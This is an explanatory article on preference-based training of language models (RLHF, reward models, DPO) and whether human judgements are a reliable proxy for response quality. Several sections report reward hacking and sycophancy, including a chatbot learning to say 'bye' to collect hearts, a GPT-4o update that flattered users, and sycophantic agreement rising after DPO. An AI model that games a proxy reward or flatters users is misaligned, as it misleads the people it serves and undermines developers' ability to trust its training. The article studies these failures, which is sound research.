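# Goodhart's law and reward hacking in preference-based training: are human preferences a reliable proxy for quality?

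## How human preferences become a training signal

Training on human preferences adjusts a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, using people's judgements of which of two responses is better. It is part of post-training, which developers do after the model has learned to predict text from a very large collection of documents. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

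In one such judgement, from late 2023, a study participant asked several chatbots at once if they knew who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL, a small model by the standards of the time, answered only "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 answered that the president was Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update, and suggested checking a recent source because political positions can change. The participant preferred GPT-4's answer. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) use this pair as the running example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians. The pair comes from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), which contains 8,011 conversations between 1,500 people and 21 models.

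GPT-4 had the facts right, since Ramaphosa had replaced Zuma in 2018. But the recorded choice doesn't include a reason. The winning answer was also longer and more guarded than the losing one, and either difference could be why it was preferred. The rest of the training process uses only the choice.

### Collecting the comparisons

These choices come from annotators, whom a developer or researcher pays or recruits to judge responses. Kirk and colleagues paid theirs £9 an hour. Each annotator wrote their own prompts, read up to four responses, and rated each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software stored the slider position as a number from 1 to 100, which annotators did not see. When two ratings differ, the higher-rated response becomes the preferred one and the other becomes the rejected one.

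More often, annotators compare responses directly. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set out the version of this process that many later projects copied. The paper's model, InstructGPT, was a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote good responses for the model to imitate. Training on about 13,000 prompts with these responses produced the base policy. A policy is the language model treated as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt, and the base policy is the model before preference optimisation. The contractors then ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt in a second set of 33,000. Ranking four responses gives six pairwise comparisons and ranking nine gives 36, so the contractors could produce many comparisons from one reading.

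### Fitting a reward model

People cannot judge every response a model writes during training, so developers train a second model to stand in for them. This reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the score. Ouyang and colleagues built theirs from a 6-billion-parameter language model by replacing its last layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs the score.

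The link between scores and choices is usually the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the score difference, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%. If A scores 0.5 higher, the probability is 1 / (1 + 0.607), so A wins about 62% of comparisons. If A scores 2 higher, it wins about 88%.

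Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. Suppose that midway through training, the Ramaphosa answer, which the participant chose, scores 0.5 above the Zuma answer. The formula gives that choice a probability of 0.62, and the penalty for this example is the negative logarithm of that probability, 0.47. If the scores were reversed, the probability would be 0.38 and the penalty 0.97. Training adjusts the scores to lower the total penalty over all the pairs.

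A score therefore has no meaning by itself, because adding 10 to the score of every response to a prompt does not change which response is predicted to be preferred. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), an account of how a team at Amazon post-trained an open model, reports the scores one reward model gave to responses in several public datasets. The responses that people had preferred in one dataset averaged −4.23 and those that people had rejected in another averaged 12.08, but this is no evidence that the rejected responses were better.

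The size of a difference measures how lopsided the annotators' choices are, not how much better one response is. If nearly all annotators notice a trivial improvement, the formula assigns it a large difference. If they split 62 to 38 over a serious error, the difference is only 0.5.

### Optimising the policy

In the last step the policy writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 prompts here, with no human labels at all. The quantity that the algorithm tries to make as large as possible is

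average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π is the policy in training, π₀ is the base policy, r is the reward model, x is a prompt from the training set, and y is a response to x sampled from π. The average is over many prompts and responses. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far π has moved from π₀. It is the average, over responses from π, of the logarithm of the ratio between each response's probability under π and its probability under π₀. It is zero if the policy has not changed. The coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalizes moving away from π₀.

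The penalty is there because the reward model is only a fitted approximation. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* that it keeps the policy near the kind of responses that the reward model scores accurately and stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of RLHF to language models, had already used the same penalty.

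A made-up case with only two possible responses, A and B, shows how much β matters. The policy that maximises the objective multiplies the base policy's probability for each response by e^(r/β), then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the base policy gives A and B equally often, and A scores 0.5 higher. With β at 1, the best policy gives A 62% of the time, which happens to match the share of annotators who preferred it. With β at 0.1, it gives A more than 99% of the time, so users almost never see B, even though the human evidence is unchanged and 38 annotators in 100 preferred B. Lowering β increases optimisation pressure, which is how strongly training or selection favours high-scoring responses.

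### Best-of-n and direct preference optimisation

Best-of-n sampling optimizes for reward without further training of the policy. The base policy writes n responses, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the top one. In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved that the KL divergence between the resulting policy and the base policy is at most log(n) − (n−1)/n, a formula researchers had long treated as exact. For n = 16 this limit is about 1.8, but when the base policy has just two equally likely answers, the true divergence never passes 0.69, however large n becomes. They also showed that the selected response scores higher than a fresh response from the base policy at most n/(n+1) of the time, which is 80% for n = 4, because each of n+1 independent draws is equally likely to score highest. This result concerns only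 the reward model's scores, so it holds even if those scores are a poor measure of quality.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, removes the separate reward model. They took the known form of the best policy and solved it for the reward. The score of a response then equals β times the logarithm of π(y)/π₀(y), plus a term that is the same for every response to that prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only differences between scores, so the shared term cancels. The policy is then the only unknown in the formula for the annotators' choices, and developers can fit it directly to the comparisons without sampling new responses. In the two-response case above, with β at 0.1, fitting a 62% preference for A makes A about 148 times as likely as B, which is the same policy that training with a separate reward model produces. In experiments with models of up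 to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as the standard method. It is simpler to run, but Liu and colleagues point out that it still assumes that one hidden score per response explains people's choices.

### Quality, judgement and prediction

Much of the debate about preference training depends on distinguishing three quantities. The first is the true quality of a response. In the South African example, that could mean correctness, which is a matter of fact. For a poem or career advice, it would have to mean something else, such as usefulness or later benefit. The second is the human judgement of that quality, here a position on a slider. The third is the reward model's prediction of that judgement, which is the only one of the three that enters the objective.

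Ouyang and colleagues' InstructGPT reward models predicted the choices of the annotators they had learned from 72.4% of the time, and those of annotators left out of training 69.6% of the time. The annotators agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so the reward models predicted a choice about as well as a second annotator would have. That is a good result for predicting human judgements, but it is no evidence of whether those judgements track quality, because even a perfect reward model would reproduce any mistaken belief the annotators shared.

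Training uses the prediction as a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what matters. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert connects this to Goodhart's law, a principle that began in monetary economics: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

### Annotators and users

Annotators are usually not the people who will use the model. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors mostly judged responses to prompts that OpenAI's customers had written, and had to guess what those customers wanted. User feedback, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, comes from people rating responses in their own conversations. They know what they wanted, but they typically rate a single response without an alternative to compare it with, and most people never rate anything.

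Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, tried to train on such ratings at Meta. Users of the company's chatbot could attach a heart to a message, and did so for about one message in a thousand. Because the hearts did not come from comparing pairs of responses, the researchers trained a model on a million examples to predict the probability that a message would receive a heart. They kept this model separate from two reward models trained on annotators' comparisons, one for helpfulness and one for safety, and varied the weight given to the hearts.

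In a live test, the version that gave hearts the most weight received 28% more of them than the version that gave them no weight, a rise from roughly 1.0 to 1.28 per thousand messages, but its helpfulness score fell by 16%. The share of responses containing the word "bye" also rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and some conversations had a farewell in every turn. Users tend to leave a heart as they sign off, so messages with "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to have one. The model had learned to say goodbye more often, which is associated with hearts but does nothing for the user. This is a small but clear case of reward hacking, in which a model gains proxy reward through behaviour that does not bring the intended quality.

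OpenAI had a more public failure in April 2025, when it added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the reward for a GPT-4o update. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, and the model became noticeably more sycophantic, flattering and endorsing users when sound judgement called for a different response. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days.

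Neither annotators nor users are clearly the better source of preference judgments. Annotators have instructions and time to check a response, but they are judging answers to someone else's question. Users are judging answers to their own questions, but their ratings often reflect a passing mood. Both groups normally judge before anyone could know whether the advice worked.

### Preferences beside checkable rewards

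Preferences are no longer the main source of reward in all post-training, because developers increasingly use automatic checks for mathematics and code, such as comparing a final answer with the known one or running code against tests. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained without RLHF because every prompt in its reinforcement learning data allowed such a check. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide from November, notes that developers often skip preference tuning for reasoning and agent work.

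When training still uses preferences, it tends to use them late and sparingly. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model, describes a second stage of reinforcement learning with 1,700 steps, of which only the last 400 included preference-based rewards. The developers had found that more of these steps could lead to reward hacking. The preferences for helpfulness came from an earlier DeepSeek model rather than directly from people. That model judged each pair of responses four times, with the responses in random order.

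Chang and colleagues placed RLHF last of eight stages for much the same reason, to shorten the time the policy spends training against a reward it can game. They used an existing open reward model instead of collecting new human judgements, and warned that a higher score from it does not always mean a better response. The stage was meant to improve qualities that no program could check, chiefly whether the final reply was concise, helpful and harmless. On a creative writing test judged by another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, this stage raised the model's win rate against an older GPT-4 from 38.6% to 53.0%.

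## The argument for training on preferences

The case for preference training is that people can usually tell a better response from a worse one, so a model that learns from enough of their choices will write better responses. How convincing this is depends first on what "better" means.

### What "quality" can mean

Suppose someone tells a chatbot that their chest has felt tight all week when they climb stairs, and asks if it is stress. The chatbot could warmly reply that it almost certainly is and suggest breathing exercises, or it could warn them that tightness during exertion can be a sign of heart disease and that they should see a doctor today. Many people would prefer the reassuring reply, but it is wrong because the symptoms don't justify that confidence.

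Quality could mean correctness, meaning that a response's claims are true and no more confident than the evidence allows. It could also mean usefulness for the task. A reply that listed forty possible causes of chest tightness might be entirely correct and still not help the person decide whether to call a doctor.

Another meaning is what the person would endorse on reflection, with a cardiologist's knowledge and time to think. They would presumably choose the warning. The last meaning is later benefit, which in this case is how their health turns out. A reply they would endorse on reflection can still fail by this measure, since a blunt warning might scare someone away from the doctor when a gentler one would have got them to go.

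Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes six possible goals for an AI system: following a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, well-being or values. Revealed preferences, which are those a person's behaviour shows, may be a very weak proxy for happiness or autonomy, according to Gabriel, because ignorance, addiction or impatience can lead people to choose things that harm them. Informed preferences are close to what a person would endorse on reflection, but nobody can observe them directly. Someone has to estimate what the person would want if they knew more, and that estimate goes beyond the data. Researchers can collect data on well-being, such as health and security, but well-being isn't all that matters, since, as Gabriel points out, stealing may be in a person's interest even if they aren't entitled to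 do it.

An annotator's choice measures none of these directly.

### The four premises

Lambert, in *Over Optimization*, describes RLHF as resting on the thought that rewards measured from annotators in a controlled setting mirror what later users want. That thought combines several claims, any of which could be false while the others are true:

1. Annotators' judgements are stable. The same person would make the same choice again, and would not reverse it because of a trivial change in how someone asked.
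2. Their judgements follow quality. When one response is better, annotators tend to choose it.
3. The judgements still follow quality after modelling and optimisation. When a policy learns to write responses that score highly on a reward model, those responses really are better, including ones unlike anything the annotators saw.
4. Immediate approval agrees with later benefit. The responses people approve of on reading them are the ones that leave them better off.

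If all of these assumptions hold, training a policy towards the responses people prefer makes it better for the people who use it. Which assumptions the argument needs depends on what "quality" means. A developer who only wants correct arithmetic doesn't need to assume that approval is linked to later benefit, but a developer of a health chatbot does.

The premises don't have to hold perfectly. If each annotator picks the better of two responses only 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote of 25 annotators picks the better one about 85% of the time. A reward model benefits in a similar way from pooling thousands of comparisons. Pooling doesn't help if the annotators make the same mistake. If 60% of them prefer the reassuring reply about chest pain, the same vote picks the wrong answer about 85% of the time. Shared bias is therefore a more serious threat to the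 argument than random inconsistency, whose effect developers can reduce by paying for more comparisons.

### Why developers chose comparisons

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, and for most things people want, nobody knows how to write one down. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a formula over the robot's sensor readings, and the robot could often score well on a simple formula without doing what people wanted. People could demonstrate the task instead, but this is hard when the robot has many joints and a body unlike their own. They can often still recognise when the robot has done the task well.

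Christiano and colleagues tested preference-based training on Atari games and simulated robots. Annotators watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one, called them equal or declined to compare them. A typical answer took three to five seconds. Each task already had a score, which the researchers hid from the learning system and used to check whether training on human choices improved its performance.

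Training on human preferences worked on most of the tasks, with between 30 minutes and five hours of human time and feedback on less than 1% of the system's behaviour. On some tasks, human feedback worked better than the real score, possibly because annotators rewarded partial progress that the score ignored. The researchers also taught a simulated robot to do a backflip with about an hour of feedback, although it was unclear how to write a reward for one. They used comparisons instead of numerical ratings because people found comparisons easier in some domains, and comparisons were just as useful for learning.

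This is good evidence that preferences can stand in for a missing reward, but robot movement is easy to judge. An annotator can see in two seconds whether a robot is moving forward, while checking whether medical advice is right takes much longer.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) extended the approach into a general research programme and stated its two assumptions: that a model can learn what users intend accurately enough, and that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. If both hold, people can train a system to do things they couldn't do themselves.

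Leike and colleagues noted that for yes-or-no questions, such as "Is it stress?", checking an answer is as hard as finding it. They argued that the user can get around this by also asking for an explanation, which is typically easier to check than to produce. That seems right for a proof or a calculation, where the user can inspect each step. It is less convincing for medicine, where a wrong explanation can sound as plausible as a correct one to an untrained reader.

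### InstructGPT

Language was a natural next application because many of the things people ask language models to do have no single correct answer. Ouyang and colleagues had annotators sort prompts from OpenAI's customers, and found that about 57% asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming and only about 18% for classification or question answering. For InstructGPT, they followed the method Stiennon and colleagues had used for summaries in 2020, but applied it to this much wider range of requests.

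In the best-known result, annotators preferred the responses of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had the same basic design but 175 billion parameters. When the two models were the same size, annotators preferred InstructGPT's responses in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples that showed it how to follow instructions.

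Some of that gain came from the written demonstrations InstructGPT learned from before preference training. Comparing InstructGPT with a model trained only on the demonstrations better isolates the effect of preference training, and InstructGPT won about 73% of those comparisons. A second group of annotators, who had supplied no training data, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original group did.

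These win rates show that training gave annotators more of what they preferred, but they can't show that the annotators preferred the right things, because the same kind of judgement was used for both training and evaluation. Two other results bear more directly on correctness. On tasks such as summarising a supplied text, where a response should add no outside information, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, although the smallest InstructGPT did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size. Both results reflect training on demonstrations as well as preferences.

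However, RLHF lowered scores on some public tests of reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues recovered most of the loss by mixing some of the original next-word training into the reinforcement learning.

### Anthropic's helpful and harmless assistant

A month later, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) reported a similar project at Anthropic in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They expected human feedback to be most valuable where people have intuitions that are "easy to elicit but difficult to formalize and automate." Annotators chatted with 52-billion-parameter models and, at each turn, chose the more helpful and honest of two responses. In separate conversations, they tried to provoke harmful behaviour and chose the more harmful response.

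The researchers mostly let the annotators decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. The two sets of judgements conflicted. A reward model trained only on helpfulness predicted the harmlessness choices much worse than chance, and vice versa, so which response was "better" depended heavily on which question the annotators were answering. Large reward models could still learn both from a mixture of the data.

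Bai and colleagues also found that preference training damaged small models' other abilities. But their models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning when the prompt contained no worked examples, and scored about the same as before when it contained some. The largest model also got better at HumanEval, a set of programming exercises graded by running the code, even though the human feedback contained almost no programming. The gain was modest, and a carefully written prompt improved the original coding model slightly more. This suggests that preference training mostly brought out an ability the model already had.

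Annotators preferred the final assistant's responses to those of professional writers about 57% of the time. Bai and colleagues advised caution about this figure, which may not carry over to real tasks. They had told annotators that "lying isn't helpful" but didn't expect them to check many facts. Annotators often chose responses with broken web links. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the annotators on only about 63% of comparisons.

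One test case shows the risk: the reward models strongly preferred a fluent answer with wrong numbers to one that admitted not knowing and suggested a search. The user had asked how American presidential elections work. The fluent answer gave the total number of electors as 270 instead of 538, and the votes needed to win as 250 instead of 270.

Across the whole test, which covered helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, the best reward model chose correctly 86% of the time, while people in another group's study averaged 75%. But in its three most confident mistakes, it preferred a polished but misleading answer to an honest admission of ignorance. People had written these answers, and the reward models had learned only from text written by other models, so the test may exaggerate how often reward models made this mistake in training.

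### Tasks with known answers

Mathematics and code allow a cleaner test because their scores do not depend on anyone's approval. In the lecture *Over-Optimization and RLHF’s Bad Reputation*, Lambert argues that newer open models have partly refuted early critics' dismissal of RLHF as "just style transfer", a change in how a model presents an answer but not in what it can do. Three of these models, Tülu 3, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, improved on a broad set of tests after a preference stage using DPO. Lambert also defends style, because presenting the same facts in a clearer order makes an answer easier to use.

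The technical report *Olmo 3* (2025) gives some of the clearest evidence for training on preferences. The Allen Institute for AI found that when further imitation of good answers brought little improvement, DPO still produced strong gains in mathematics and code. It then ran 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning with checkable rewards on the model both with and without DPO. The model without DPO caught up on some tests but did not finish ahead on any.

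In those pairs, however, a model with 32 billion parameters wrote the preferred response and one with 0.6 billion wrote the rejected response. No person chose between them, and the labels relied on the assumption that the larger model would usually write the better answer. The gains are therefore stronger evidence for learning from comparisons than for human judgement.

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports tests of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 after each stage of its training. The model's rate of sycophantic agreement with users more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through the later reinforcement learning. Preference pairs made by the large-versus-small rule raised this rate more than pairs that a GPT model had judged.

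In *Sequent-Prover* (2026), preference training mainly made models more reliable on problems they could already sometimes solve. The models solve logic problems in a form that a computer can check. At 27 billion parameters, the model trained with DPO had a verified-correct rate 4.6 percentage points higher than the model trained only to imitate examples. But models trained by the two methods solved almost the same problems. At 4 billion parameters, both models solved 7,213 problems at least once, the DPO model alone solved another 25, and the imitation model alone solved another 8.

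Preference training does not always improve results. *BPO* (2025) compares training methods on a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, using five sets of competition problems. The original model averaged 35.0%, and imitation raised this to 44.4%. Standard DPO reached only 41.0%, while the paper's own variant of DPO reached 46.7%. On the 2024 AIME, a hard American school competition with 30 problems, the original model solved seven problems and the standard DPO model solved two (6.7%).

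The effect of preference training also depends on the data. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) compares public preference datasets by using each to train the same two models with DPO. Training on a dataset of code comparisons improved the models' programming, but general datasets gave better results on mathematics, reasoning and following instructions. Lambert's lecture also quotes a 2023 report in which the Qwen developers found that DPO raised human preference ratings but lowered benchmark scores.

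Of the recent work, *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) involves people most closely in producing the data. It combined human checks with labels from language models guided by human preferences to build 40 million preference pairs. Reward models trained on data from this process did well at predicting human preferences and at identifying objectively correct answers. So preference data can carry a good deal of information about correctness, at least when people verify some of it carefully rather than choosing quickly without checking facts.

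### Are preferences the right target?

All of this evidence concerns how well preferences measure something else. Some philosophers and AI researchers object that preferences would be the wrong target even if developers could measure them perfectly.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues at length that people construct preferences from their values and reasons, and that a bare preference leaves those reasons out. Two annotators might both choose the warning about chest pain, one because it is honest and the other because it sounds like a doctor. But they would disagree about a confident, professional-sounding answer that was false. A developer who knows only what people chose can't tell which pattern the model should carry over to new cases.

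They also argue that some options can't be ranked on a single scale. Their example is a choice between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. Someone may be unable to say which is better, without thinking them equally good. If the options were equally good, adding a small sum of money to one side would settle the choice, and usually it doesn't. A reward model can't represent this, because it must score one option higher or score both the same. Letting annotators decline to compare, as Christiano and colleagues did, keeps such pairs out of the training data, but the reward model still gives both options a score.

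Preferences also change, and AI systems can change them. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that if the goal is only to satisfy the preferences people express, a system that respects their choices looks the same as one that has shaped what they want. People who have lived with deprivation may also come to accept it and ask for little, as Gabriel notes, citing the economist Amartya Sen. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) gives the more everyday example of a person who clicks on a link without benefiting from it or acting on their values.

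Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align an AI system with standards suited to its role, which the people it affects should negotiate. For a general chatbot, the standard would be that of a good assistant, who would admit when it is unsure what someone wants, not pretend that a hard choice has an obvious answer, and refuse to help one person harm another.

Defenders of preference training can reply that a proxy can be useful without defining what is good. Doctors use body temperature to guide treatment without believing that health is a temperature. Similarly, a developer can train on preferences because they carry information about correctness or benefit, while judging success by something else. Philosophers distinguish a standard of rightness, which defines what makes an action good, from a decision procedure, a practical way of choosing. Preferences could be part of a good decision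 procedure even if they are a poor standard of rightness.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues largely accept this. They conclude that preferences "can serve as proxies for our values", and they think a single reward is reasonable for limited tasks such as planning a trip or solving maths homework, where people know how to trade one consideration against another. They also point out that annotators in RLHF are usually judging how well a response meets a criterion, such as helpfulness or truthfulness, rather than reporting personal wishes.

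Much of the disagreement, then, is about which question annotators should answer and who should set the criteria. Changing the question could help, but it would not make annotators better at spotting a false medical claim. Whether preferences are a good enough proxy for quality remains an empirical question, and the answer depends on the four premises.

The difficulty with this reply is that a reinforcement learning algorithm has only the reward model's score to go on, unless developers build in a second source of information. A doctor whose patient is getting worse despite a normal temperature will stop relying on the thermometer, but the algorithm keeps maximising the score even if developers regard it as a rough guide. The KL penalty doesn't measure whether a change was an improvement.

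## Whether annotators have stable preferences

Survey researchers and psychologists had reasons to doubt the first premise, that annotators' judgements are stable, long before anyone trained a chatbot.

### Answers without opinions

In 1947 the American market researcher Sam Gill asked people for their view of the Metallic Metals Act, which did not exist, and offered four possible answers. About 70% claimed to have an opinion. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that on several real political questions, people's answers in one interview barely predicted their later answers. Many seemed to have no opinion and to have picked an answer to be polite or to avoid looking ignorant. Researchers call such an answer a non-attitude.

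The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it, using whatever considerations come to mind. In 1971, he and Sarah Lichtenstein had found that people would choose one gamble over another but put a higher price on the one they had turned down. People also make different choices about a treatment when it is described as having a "90% survival rate" than when it is described as having a "10% mortality rate". A constructed preference still carries some information, because it reflects considerations the person cares about, but they might think of different ones on another day.

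### Four kinds of response

*Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) applies this research to RLHF. It divides annotators' responses into four types and illustrates them with cases from PRISM in which one person rated the same response to the same prompt more than once.

| Type | What the response reflects | Example | One person's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference, only the need to answer | "Hello", answered with "Hi there! How can I help you today?" | 10, 50, 100 |
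| Constructed preference | A judgement put together on the spot | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
| Measurement artefact | A fault in the task, or a misreading | A chatbot repeats the prompt word for word | 47, 1 |
| Genuine preference | A real view, which may still be unsettled | A chatbot agrees that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person | 63, 85 |

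Ghafouri and colleagues would treat each type differently. They would discard or down-weight non-attitudes, ask better questions where people construct their preferences, and fix the task where it causes artefacts. They would train on genuine preferences, which should stay the same after a delay or a change of wording.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) deliberately produced an annotation artefact. They asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants who had to supply the right figure whenever they flagged an error accepted more wrong figures than the others did, because flagging an error took more work.

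### Repeated ratings

Ghafouri and colleagues measured how common inconsistency is in PRISM and in a second dataset, from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people each rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues searched for pairs of similar items that one person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points, roughly one standard deviation of the score differences within a person. By this standard, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent.

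Both figures probably overstate the instability, because similar items can deserve different scores. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs had identical prompts and identical responses. The PluriHarms figure comes from seven pairs of prompts, and in four of them the researchers considered one prompt more harmful. In 106 of the 240 cases counted as inconsistent, the annotator had given that prompt the higher score, as a careful annotator should.

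The other three PluriHarms pairs are a better test because each pair is the same request worded two ways. Scores for the two versions were within 15 points of each other 70.8% of the time and more than 30 points apart 16.7% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version of it.

The researchers looked most closely at 44 PRISM pairs in which the prompt, response and model were the same. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. They chose these pairs because the scores differed by 15 points or more, so the sample can't show how often people contradict themselves. The classification also depended on the researchers' own view of whether anyone could have a preference about, say, a greeting, so it is unsurprising that all 18 cases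 involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges were classed as non-attitudes.

Annotators with stable preferences could still have given the greeting scores of 10, 50 and 100. PRISM annotators often rated several responses side by side, so the greeting could have scored 100 when it was the best response on the screen and 10 when it was the worst. Kirk and colleagues also acknowledged that their slider adds some noise to each person's ratings. Preference training usually keeps only the order of the scores, so a score can change a lot without changing which response is preferred.

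Ghafouri and colleagues also tested whether inconsistency affects group decisions. They measured how much each PluriHarms annotator's scores varied within a theme, such as privacy, compared with random sets of that annotator's scores. They then simulated majority votes by five annotators on whether each prompt was harmful, and report that removing the more inconsistent annotators flipped the majority label for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half also gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average, so the inconsistency was not just random noise around a shared mean.

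This result is weaker than it sounds. The headline figure seems to add together two counts from the detailed results: 17 labels that flipped when only the more consistent half voted, and another 11 that flipped when only the less consistent half voted. The first count is 11% of labels if the test covered all 150 prompts. The measure of inconsistency is also questionable. Li and colleagues wrote prompts that ranged from harmless to clearly harmful, so an annotator who distinguished carefully between mild and serious privacy requests could count as inconsistent. They also chose mostly borderline prompts, whose labels flip easily. Ghafouri and colleagues did not train a model on the filtered ratings, and they leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

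### Repeated comparisons

A more direct test of preference data is to show people the same two responses again. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that remember personal details, included a small test of this kind. Participants compared pairs of answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response 51 times, or 68%. The rate was 74% where they had first called one response "much better" and 59% where they had called it "slightly better".

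With only 75 comparisons, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from the high 50s to the high 70s, and the gap between strong and slight preferences could be chance. Some mismatches may also have been changes to "about the same" rather than reversals. But the pattern makes sense, and *Compare without Despair* (2024) also reports that people chose more consistently between two models' outputs when the outputs were easier to tell apart. The memory researchers considered the slight preferences too unreliable and used only the strong ones in their reward model experiments.

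People's broader wishes seem steadier. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited 530 PRISM participants back two years later and showed them what they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave. 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences, although agreeing with one's own old statement is easier than writing the same thing again. The participants also talked to four models at once, then rated and ranked the conversations in the same session. A person's ratings and rankings put the same model first only 68.8% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. This resembles the old experiments on gambles, in which the method of asking changed the answer.

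### Random errors and errors that lean one way

Annotators could have a 68% repeat rate if they had a fixed preference about every pair but flipped a coin instead of consulting it 40% of the time. Both of an annotator's answers to a pair would then reflect the preference in 36% of cases (0.6 × 0.6), and those answers would always match. In the other 64%, at least one answer would be a coin flip, so the two would match half the time. The total is 36% + 32% = 68%.

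Now suppose 80% of annotators really prefer response A to response B. If 40% of their answers are coin flips, the share choosing A is

0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.68

Response A still wins when some answers are coin flips, because coin flips pull every preference towards 50% but never past it, which leaves the ranking unchanged. Recovering that ranking takes more answers, though. A majority of five annotators would pick A about 94% of the time without coin flips, and it takes 17 annotators to do as well with them.

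Errors that consistently favor one option, by contrast, can reverse the majority preference. Suppose the same 40% of answers all go to B because of something irrelevant, such as its length. A's share is then 0.6 × 0.8 = 48%, so B wins, and collecting more answers would not change that. Closer preferences take fewer biased answers to reverse. If 80% of people truly prefer A, B wins once more than 37.5% of answers are biased, but if only 60% prefer A, about 17% is enough.

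The reworded PluriHarms prompts show both patterns. For two versions of a question about security research, 22% of annotators gave scores more than 30 points apart, but the average scores were almost the same, at 48 and 49, because the individual swings cancelled out. For the reactor prompts, 24% of annotators gave scores that far apart, and the averages were 80 and 65. A larger group of similar annotators would probably reproduce that gap, because the wording shifted scores in one direction overall.

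Random errors can also change what a reward model learns if they affect some qualities more than others. Suppose annotators prefer accurate answers 80% of the time when they check them, but guess at random when they don't, which reduces the rate to 68% in the data. In the Bradley-Terry model, this lowers the score difference for accuracy from 1.39 to 0.75. Tone is easy to judge, so annotators don't need to guess, and they prefer a friendly tone 70% of the time, which gives a score difference of 0.85. A reward model that adds these effects together would score a friendly, inaccurate answer above an accurate, unfriendly one, even though the annotators care more about accuracy.

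### Replies to the problem

There is good evidence that instability in individual preferences averages out when the question is what a group prefers. *LLMAdBench* (2026) compares different ways to place advertisements in chatbot responses. When the researchers repeatedly split the human judgements into random halves, the two halves gave almost the same preferences, with a reliability of about 0.97 out of 1. In the *PRISM-X* experiment, ratings and the amounts people said they would pay also put the four models in the same overall order, despite the inconsistency in individual favourites. But two halves of a group will also agree on any bias they share, so high reliability doesn't show that the group is right.

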